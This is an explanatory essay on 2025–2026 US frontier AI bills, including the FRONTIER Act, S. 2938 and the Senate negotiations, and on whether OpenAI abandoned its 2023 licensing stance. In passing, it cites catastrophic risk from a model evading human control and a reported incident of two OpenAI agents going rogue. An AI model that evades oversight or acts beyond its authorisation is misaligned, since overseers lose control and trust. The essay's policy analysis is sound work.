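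Bullock (2026), in the legal analysis *Congress Should Do Something*, could not find a clear answer to what would happen if an IVO found a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalize a developer for not hiring an IVO or for denying it records, but a developer that hired one and gave it records might be free to ignore its advice. Bullock thought CAISI might fix this through regulations, although he expected courts to be skeptical. He still called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced.

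Bullock thought the preemption clause made the draft harmful overall. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Everyone agreed that this covered the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to judge laws by their practical effect, whatever their wording, and to strike down many others. His examples include a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the sponsors had reason to keep their clause shorter and narrower.

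### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill on July 23, 2026. The bill is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors changed the rules considerably in seven weeks.

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
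| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Government power to stop a model | Court injunctions against violations | Injunctions, plus emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development, for three years | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
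| Whistleblower protection | Included | Absent |

The bill is stricter than the draft in some ways and more lenient in others. A company that opposed the draft but supported the bill may have done so because fewer developers need an IVO, because preemption no longer expires, or because the bill gives the government emergency powers.

Larger developers have more duties. A frontier developer is any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the day of release, including the results of its risk assessments. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow it. Very large developers also need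 an IVO.

Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement closely resembles the registration that Altman offered in his written testimony as an alternative to licensing. The statement lists the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. The bill does not expressly empower officials to refuse a complete statement, and the penalty for operating without one is only $10,000 a day.

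Foreign and open-weight developers are not exempt. A foreign developer that trains its models cheaply may never reach the higher tiers, however, and releasing a model's weights can itself require a new report. Officials may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

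### How the verification organizations would work

The FRONTIER Act would create revocable licenses for IVOs, not developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the rules. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff qualifications and how it would follow up on problems. The Under Secretary would have to approve every element of the plan.

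The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the IVO loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives an IVO a strong reason to write down its doubts. Developers still choose which IVO to hire, which puts some pressure on IVOs to be lenient, but an IVO that gives in to that pressure risks losing its license.

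Lawsuits would add little accountability for IVOs. People could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

Suppose a very large developer receives an IVO's report on March 1. The Under Secretary gets it at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. The schedule is then:

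1. By March 15, the developer tells the IVO how it has responded, or will respond, to the recommendations.
2. Within seven days, and so by March 22 at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
3. By March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary this opinion and a summary of the main findings. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

The IVO must report at least every six months and issue a supplement within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal model use. An IVO could therefore examine a model that has never been released to the public, which S. 2938 does not clearly guarantee.

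However, the IVO mostly judges the developer's safety practices and does not have to clear each model. If it reported on March 1, the developer could release a new model in May without waiting for the next report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, for example after a major change to a model, but the bill does not require the developer to wait for that either.

The IVO's standard is also unusual in that safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading human control. An IVO that expected AI to cure several major diseases might accept a risk that a more skeptical one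 would reject. Altman had described independent experts checking scores on particular questions, which would leave much less to judgment.

The gap that Bullock found in the draft is smaller but remains. A very large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for not hiring an IVO, obstructing it, failing to respond to its report or misleading the government. None of these penalties expressly covers failing to make a fix the IVO recommends. The Under Secretary must issue rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which may narrow the gap further. If the IVO believes that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can stop the model.

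Developers would have to hire an IVO starting a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client. If the rules took the full 180 days, this duty would begin about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. If no suitable organization ever applied, the duty would never begin.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" means present or impending, which leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

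The first order is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time.

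A model could stay off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not intervene until there was a final order, so for the first 45 days the developer might be able to appeal only to the department that issued the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

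An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This matters for open-weight models, but once thousands of people have copied the weights, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and those who knowingly act together with them.

The bill's emergency power would also limit the government, because no official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model by any other means on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause has an obvious precedent in the Trump administration's use of export controls on June 12, 2026, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. He called this a de facto licensing regime and complained that the company got no due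 process.

Even without the FRONTIER Act, developers would be subject to federal control. The bill would give a developer facing a ban written reasons, a hearing and eventually court review. Officials could still try to avoid these procedures by citing another ground for the ban, such as espionage.

### State law and the bill's progress in the House

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The auditing clause also covers any requirement that a developer get "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" to build or release a model, if the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. A state therefore probably could not license frontier developers for this purpose, even though the bill creates no federal license.

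States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors and apply general laws. Their attorneys general could also receive the reports the bill requires and sue developers to enforce it. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Trahan as saying that developers would get "a single, clear national standard." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, but thought it could pass.

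The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, according to Solender. The FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 will both expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

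### The Senate talks and Warner's bill

The Senate had its best chance to act in September 2026. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone within years, and several AI executives had called for slowing its development. Thune, by then majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Nobody published the text, so the only evidence of what it contained is senators' statements and what aides and lobbyists told reporters.

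Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that they also wanted the government to be able to block certain models, with a role for the federal courts. A later Reuters story, carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

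A duty of care specifies what a company must achieve but not how. This gives developers flexibility, but they may not learn what counts as reasonable until there is a dispute. Under an approval rule, a developer would at least know before release whether the government was satisfied.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would apply to the most advanced models, let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, and override state AI laws. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said publicly that he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, a narrower set of dangers than S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act covers.

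*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the next week. By the following morning, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, had publicly raised concerns, and the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Cantwell also released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

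A coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). A bill overriding state laws would not have met the last of these demands. President Trump, by contrast, had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described his opposition to regulation as an obstacle to consensus.

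By September 29 the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

The same day, Cruz blocked a vote on a separate bill from Mark Warner of Virginia by objecting to it. Unlike the bipartisan proposals above, this was a Democratic bill. It would have provided for access to advanced models 45 days before their release, so developers would have known roughly how much delay to plan for, which they would not under S. 2938. Because one senator's objection can stop a bill that needs unanimous consent, the block is little indication of how many senators would have voted for it. Cruz did not necessarily oppose all federal control over releases, since he had spent the month negotiating over a power to block models.

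### Which proposals come closest to a license

Romney's outline and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework are the closest to Altman's 2023 plan for licenses, mandatory tests and audits, because both would have required developers to get permission. They are among the least detailed proposals, and neither is still before Congress.

Of the bills introduced in the Congress that ends in January 2027, S. 2938 comes closest to requiring a license at release. A developer that had not cooperated could not deploy its model, and the Energy Department would have to draft licensing requirements for Congress to consider. The FRONTIER Act's rules for models already released are closer to Altman's plan. Its audits are the strongest, and an emergency order could take a model off the market, much as revoking a license would. But developers would not have to prove a model safe before selling it.

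A dash in the table marks a part for which there is no known provision.

| Proposal | License for developers | Tests before release | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes, from an independent oversight body | Required to hold a license | By the oversight body |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill, 2023 | No | Self-certification, for critical uses | — |
| Romney group's outline and bill, 2024 | Yes, to release a model, in the outline | Government review of safeguards | — |
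| S. 2938, 2025 | No, but the Energy Department must recommend licensing requirements | Mandatory participation, with no pass mark | Third-party assessments where feasible |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No | Voluntary government testing | By a licensed IVO, every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No, but large developers must register | Developer publishes its own risk assessments | Yearly for large developers; by a licensed IVO at least every six months for very large ones |
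| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | No, but the government could block some models | Under negotiation | — |
| Warner's bill, 2026 (Democratic) | — | Access 45 days before release | — |

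## The view that support faded once rules became specific

Critics were already accusing OpenAI of backing away from licensing before S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act existed. Their main evidence is Altman's testimony on May 8, 2025, his first to Congress in two years. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that a government approval process for AI would be "disastrous." In their view, company leaders supported licensing while it was only an idea and dropped it when somebody might impose it.

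### The charge against Altman

Marcus (2025), who had testified beside Altman in 2023, made the harshest case in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*. He wrote that Altman "sang an entirely different tune" on his return and was now actively resisting regulation. Marcus had believed Altman in 2023 and concluded that he probably shouldn't have. He thinks Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room" and tells people what they want to hear.

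Marcus's best evidence comes from 2023. He says OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was asking the Senate for regulation, and that Altman at one point threatened to pull the company out of Europe. If so, OpenAI was backing a vague idea while resisting a detailed text, which fits the claim that it likes regulation only in the abstract. But it also means that OpenAI's support did not fade over time, because it held both positions from the start.

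Reporters described a change without going as far as Marcus. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, a news summary on a legal site, called the testimony a "striking reversal" and noted that a licensing agency had been Altman's "number one" recommendation. Fortune's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described it as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, when he mentioned AI safety dozens of times. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused him of "opposing all meaningful regulation."

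Goldman's observation that references to safety were absent in 2025 is nearly right. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) included a short paragraph saying that AGI had to be safe and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. The rest of the written statement is about growth, and in it he asks for more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers. He does not mention a license, an agency or an outside audit. He was not answering a question when he wrote the statement, so the omission is better evidence of a change than most of what he said aloud.

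The criticism continued after the hearing. In April 2026, Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* (2026) reported that critics saw OpenAI's latest policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism."

### The question that drew the word "disastrous"

*Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a transcript, shows that Altman was answering a loaded question from Cruz, who chaired the hearing. Cruz first said that "standards" is often a code word for regulations and that such rules had killed tech in Europe. He then attacked SB 1047, a California bill he said would have created a "DMV for AI model registration." Finally, he asked how harmful it would be to winning the AI race "if America goes down the road of the EU" and sets up "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI."

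"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

The question therefore concerned both European rules and government approval, and Altman did not separate them. He said little about approval in his explanation. He talked about rules that might limit the data American companies could train on, obstacles to building infrastructure and making chips, and the danger of losing users to foreign products. He added that he was nervous about the government setting standards too early, but did not object to a public body adopting standards the industry had developed.

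Cruz had also conflated several different policies. The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release. The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. As thezvi describes it, the bill would have required frontier developers to tell the state when they were training a model, share their safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophe. Those requirements are much milder than the license Altman had proposed.

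Altman rejected a process in which the government decides whether a model is safe to deploy, but some of the coverage simplified the exchange in a way that hurt him. Lima-Strong wrote that he had called it disastrous to require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out." Altman had not objected to vetting, and later in the hearing he said that external testers had found many problems OpenAI had missed. Smith, testifying beside him for Microsoft, described a joint safety board on which the two companies decide together whether a model is safe to deploy.

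Even so, Altman's own 2023 plan had given the government much of that power. He could have told Cruz that he opposed the European approach while still wanting a narrow approval rule for the most dangerous models, but he did not.

He deserves the same allowance here as for his answers to Graham's leading questions in 2023. What he told other senators is more informative.

### What Altman said he would accept

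| Senator | Question | Altman's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) | Do we need the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards? | "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." |
| Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) | Is a risk-based approach the best way to regulate AI without stifling innovation? | Yes, it "makes a lot of sense" |
| Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) | Is self-regulation sufficient for now? | No, "some policy is good," but it could easily go too far |
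| John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) | Could voluntary evaluations by independent experts help validate a company's own tests? | Yes, external testers were already "a critical part" of OpenAI's process |
| Cynthia Lummis (R-Wyoming) | What would a patchwork of state rules do? | It would be "quite bad"; a single light-touch federal framework would be "fine" |
| Ted Cruz (R-Texas) | Would you support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI rules, or some federal preemption? | Unsure what the period meant, but one light-touch federal approach "sounds great" |

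Marcus's claim that Altman tried to block regulation "at every turn" is too strong, given Altman's answers to Klobuchar, Schatz and Lummis. Klobuchar's question is especially relevant because she had just mentioned her bill with Thune, which had full legal text. Altman did not endorse the bill itself, which was fairly mild, but the existence of a specific draft did not stop him from endorsing its general approach.

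However, none of the answers commits OpenAI to a legal duty. Hickenlooper's question included the word "voluntarily", so Altman did not have to say whether he still wanted compulsory audits. He was the least keen of the four witnesses on NIST, while Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave all answered yes.

Altman told Cruz that the country needed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." Thezvi took this to mean no regulation at all. That reading is a little unfair, since a company can publish a safety framework or report an incident without delaying anything. But a test that a model must pass before release always takes some time, so the phrase rules out the core of the 2023 plan.

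Delay was also Altman's main complaint about Europe. When Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong there, Altman said that OpenAI's new features and models often reached Europeans late because of a long process before release, and that it was painful for users to be months behind people elsewhere. In 2023 he had proposed an agency even though he warned Welch that it might slow American industry. Two years later he seemed to see the same risk of delay as a reason not to have one.

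Altman came closest to explaining his change in position when he told Schatz, "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" that policy could go too far and have really bad consequences. He did not say what he had learned. Schatz had introduced his question by saying that nobody, even on the Democratic side of the committee, was proposing European-style preapproval, and neither man mentioned that Altman had once proposed something close to it.

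### Brad Smith's change of position

Smith's testimony has attracted less criticism than Altman's, although his change of position is at least as hard to explain. He endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework in 2023. In May 2025, answering Cruz's question after Altman, he said he agreed and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements," at the state or federal level.

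A license that a developer needs before it can release a model is a pre-approval requirement. In 2023 Smith spoke of licenses for advanced AI models, which suggests that each model would need one. His two statements would perhaps be consistent if he had meant a license for the company, which it would get once, as a bank does, and keep as it released new products.

Smith still supported government scrutiny. When Cruz asked him about the ten-year learning period, he said that letting the federal government lead would help the industry, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews." He may have meant reviews that could not block a release, or only that states should stay out of the matter. Either way, he was the only one of the four witnesses to bring up government review before release as something useful.

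His case also makes Marcus's explanation look incomplete. Even if Altman habitually pleases his audience, that would not explain why Microsoft's president made a similar move on the same day. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that all four executives had pressed for minimal regulation, and that the tone among lawmakers had shifted dramatically in the same direction.

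### OpenAI's offer to the White House

OpenAI had put its new position in writing eight weeks before the hearing. On March 13, 2025, Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025).

The first proposal was for a federal program overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps created by reworking the AI Safety Institute, which the department renamed CAISI that June. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." The government could test models at secure federal sites, help coordinate technical standards, and give companies classified intelligence about threats to their systems. In return, participants would get easier routes to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state laws on frontier model security. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example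 of such a law.

The company counted 781 AI bills that state lawmakers had already introduced that year. It argued that China would benefit from them, because states could enforce their rules more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

OpenAI was offering very little beyond what it already did. At the May hearing, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico thanked Altman and Smith for their companies' continuing work with the AI Safety Institute. Preemption would have been a large and valuable concession in return. Lehane wrote that developers should have freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards," and that the government should hold them accountable if they didn't, but a company that stays out of a voluntary program faces no penalty under it.

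This document is the strongest evidence of a retreat. OpenAI wrote it at leisure, without a senator's leading question, and replaced a revocable license, mandatory tests and outside audits with a voluntary program. If OpenAI had objected only to fifty sets of state rules, it could have asked for one mandatory federal rule instead. Meyer (2025) drew the contrast at the time in the Fortune article *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, writing that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times" but that times had changed.

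The best defense of OpenAI is that it was writing to a new administration that disliked regulation and had invited ideas for strengthening American AI. A company may ask such a government for less regulation than it would accept. That would explain why OpenAI didn't request a licensing agency, but not why it also insisted that everything be voluntary.

### Silence on S. 2938

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, introduced six months later, was a natural test of what the companies wanted. None of the six leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) appears to have commented publicly on it.

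Press coverage of Hawley and Blumenthal's AI evaluation bill gave developers plenty of occasion to object. The first report, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), quoted only the two sponsors. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* added praise from Brad Carson, the president of ARI, who called the bill "a welcome show of bipartisan support." Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) also carried no company's comment. It reported that models would have to meet safety criteria before deployment, which made the bill sound stricter than it is, since the text sets no pass mark. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) named OpenAI and xAI among the developers that would have to submit to testing.

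The companies may have lobbied on the bill in private or left the work to trade associations, but they did comment on other AI legislation. In the same week, Newsom signed SB 53, the California law that requires the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic had publicly urged the state to pass it. In a letter that November opposing a federal ban on such laws, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, quoted OpenAI as being "pleased" with SB 53 and counted Meta among the companies that thought it was the right direction (Matsui, 2025).

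SB 53 required much less of the companies than S. 2938 did, and it had a real chance of becoming law. Either difference could explain the companies' silence. S. 2938 went to Cruz's committee and has not advanced since, according to *S. 2938* on the bill tracker Legisletter. A year later, sources told Semafor that the bill Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar and Thune was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

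A company gains little by attacking a bill that seems likely to die anyway, and praising one may annoy the White House, so silence is weak evidence of opposition. If, hypothetically, a company opposed to S. 2938 would have stayed silent 95 percent of the time and a company in favor 80 percent of the time, someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should raise the chance of opposition to only 54 percent after seeing silence.

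Anthropic shows why a company's silence on a bill is a poor guide to its position. It seems to have said nothing about S. 2938, but in June 2026 it asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026). It was also not generally reluctant to side with Hawley, since Amodei publicly agreed with him about keeping advanced American chips out of Chinese data centers.

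OpenAI evidently thought the Energy Department could keep a model's weights safe. Altman had told Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, that OpenAI had already given a copy of its weights to the national laboratories, which the department oversees, and that no other outside organization had received one. OpenAI might still have objected to the bill's provision letting the department demand a model's weights, because it had chosen to share its weights with the laboratories and could set the terms.

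OpenAI's silence on the bill is some evidence that Altman no longer wanted his 2023 plan. The sponsors had led the hearing where he proposed it, and their bill pointed toward licensing, so a strong supporter of licensing would probably have commented. Critics can fairly claim that OpenAI stopped asking for licensing, which is a weaker claim than that it opposed the bill.

### Whether specific text can explain the change

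S. 2938 cannot have caused the reversal, because Altman called prior approval disastrous 144 days before the senators introduced the bill, and OpenAI sent its submission to the White House even earlier.

Cruz's wording at the 2025 Senate hearing was more hostile than Kennedy's at the 2023 hearing, but the idea of government approval was no more specific. If Altman's answer changed while the proposal stayed vague, something other than specificity must have changed his mind, perhaps commercial interest, Chinese competition or the new administration.

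Supporters of the specificity explanation can reply that other detailed rules existed by then. OpenAI had watched Europe write the AI Act and California write SB 1047, and it complained about both in 2025. Altman may have learned from them what burdens regulation imposes in practice, which would fit what he told Schatz.

This version of the argument is stronger, but it doesn't easily explain what OpenAI did next. If the company had learned that badly drafted rules cause delay, it would be expected to ask for better ones, with firm deadlines and a narrow definition of the models they covered. Instead, it asked for a voluntary program. It is also hard to see SB 1047 as the source of that lesson, because a company willing to accept a revocable federal license should not have found the bill's duties shocking, unless its real complaint was that a state would enforce them.

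OpenAI's interest in legislation did not keep shrinking as federal proposals became more detailed. In early June 2026, Altman still planned to argue in Washington against mandatory government approval of new models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Goargula AI News (2026). On July 29, six days after the FRONTIER Act's sponsors filed its full text, he said on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked the shift to an incident in which two of OpenAI's agents went rogue.

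Altman attributes the failure of his 2023 proposal to Congress. In September 2026, he told Axios that he had expected lawmakers to create a "basic framework" after his first testimony, and that people find it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He is partly right, since Congress had passed no such framework by the time he returned to testify in 2025. But when Cantwell asked him at that hearing about NIST standards, a modest measure, he said he didn't think they were needed.

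## The view that support was conditional and has held

OpenAI says it has always wanted federal rules for the few most capable AI systems and has objected only to particular designs. Lehane, by then its chief global affairs officer, gave a version of this account in spring 2026, in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. He said that because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI was encouraging large states to copy one another's AI safety laws and so create "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level."

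The state laws Lehane had in mind don't match either of OpenAI's earlier federal proposals. California's and New York's laws mainly require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. These requirements are much weaker than the license Altman described in 2023, but stronger than the voluntary program OpenAI proposed to the White House in March 2025. Lehane could still be right in a looser sense if OpenAI has consistently wanted one national rule for frontier models.

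There is some evidence of continuity from the years in between. In 2024 OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have formally established the US AI Safety Institute as a federal body. Li quotes the company's praise for the institute in *OpenAI supports legislation to shape the future of AI*. The institute, now CAISI, is central to everything OpenAI proposed in 2026. But under the bill, the institute would have set standards and guidelines, and a company can support that work without accepting any duty to follow them.

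In its June 3, 2026, policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promises to be ready to "update our positions as we learn more." So a change of position refutes the company's account only if the conditions Altman attached to his support in 2023 cannot explain the change.

### The June blueprint

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint dated June 2, 2026, is OpenAI's fullest federal proposal. In it, OpenAI asks Congress to start from the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to test their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, report critical incidents, secure their unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties and get no blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

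OpenAI also wants government testing, which goes beyond the three state laws. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the process would work like this:

1. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer submits it to CAISI. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.
2. CAISI recommends ways to reduce the risks. Its role is "not to approve or block deployments."
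3. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
4. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, the developer may release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 45 days, and on day 40 CAISI reports that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could release it on day 41, provided it published the finding and explained its decision. It might be punished later, because OpenAI also wants a duty to "implement appropriate safeguards" and consequences for companies that neglect their safety obligations. But if CAISI were short of staff and had not finished by day 45, the developer could release the model before anyone knew about the danger.

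Khan (2026), in a markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. She adds that the annual auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. Because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, she thinks the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

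Some readers liked the blueprint because CAISI could not block a release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the proposal reasonable and argued that having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classification, would keep the proposal from becoming a licensing regime. Thezvi quotes him in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* and largely agrees about the tests. If the results were alarming enough, thezvi expects that national security officials would step in whether or not the law required it, and that the major developers would cooperate. Ten days after the blueprint's date, the government showed that it could step in when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

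Thezvi called the document "highly reasonable," a verdict that carries some weight because he had accused Altman a year earlier of opposing all meaningful regulation. His reservations were mostly about enforcement. He doubted that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own, and he feared that officials would enforce the law selectively or not at all. He also expected Congress to weaken state laws that were already compromises, and thought it might never return to the subject once it had overridden the states.

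That last worry is partly about timing. OpenAI wrote that Congress should override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place," which could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that CAISI can run it, and those might be several years apart. Khan warns of a gap in which the state laws are gone and the federal tests do not yet work, since there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to test for, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors.

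### A national rule built from state laws

OpenAI calls its state strategy "reverse federalism." The company lobbies large states to pass nearly identical laws, which would in practice give developers one national standard. Congress would then write that standard into federal law and override the state versions. Lehane told Politico that he had copied the plan from the tech industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists won similar laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they did not let people sue. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong safety rules this time.

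The strategy fits the company's account fairly well, although it can look like a reversal because OpenAI had asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state laws. A company that most wants a single federal rule, and can't get one, may reasonably prefer matching state laws to fifty different ones. OpenAI had been looking for a shortcut to uniform rules since at least August 2025, when Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, wrote to Newsom about letting federal and international frameworks count toward compliance with state law.

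Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both California's SB 53 and its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, and had diluted New York's law. Calvin has a grievance against OpenAI, which subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, and this makes his comments on Illinois more valuable. He had expected OpenAI to lobby there for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. Instead, it endorsed SB 315, which added mandatory third-party audits, before the legislature had passed the bill. Calvin called this "a deliberate reset" after a period in which OpenAI's approach had looked haphazard.

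In July, OpenAI argued for limits on the states' role. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that state laws should all include a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "mission creep," meaning states taking on national security decisions or highly technical reviews. He said that work belonged to federal experts, who have access to classified systems.

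In the same post, published eight days before the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Lehane also praised the Great American AI Act draft. He called it "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support, but didn't name them. A company that liked regulation only in the abstract would probably have been less friendly to detailed legal text. But the praise carried little risk, since the draft was long, covered many subjects and included the preemption that OpenAI wanted.

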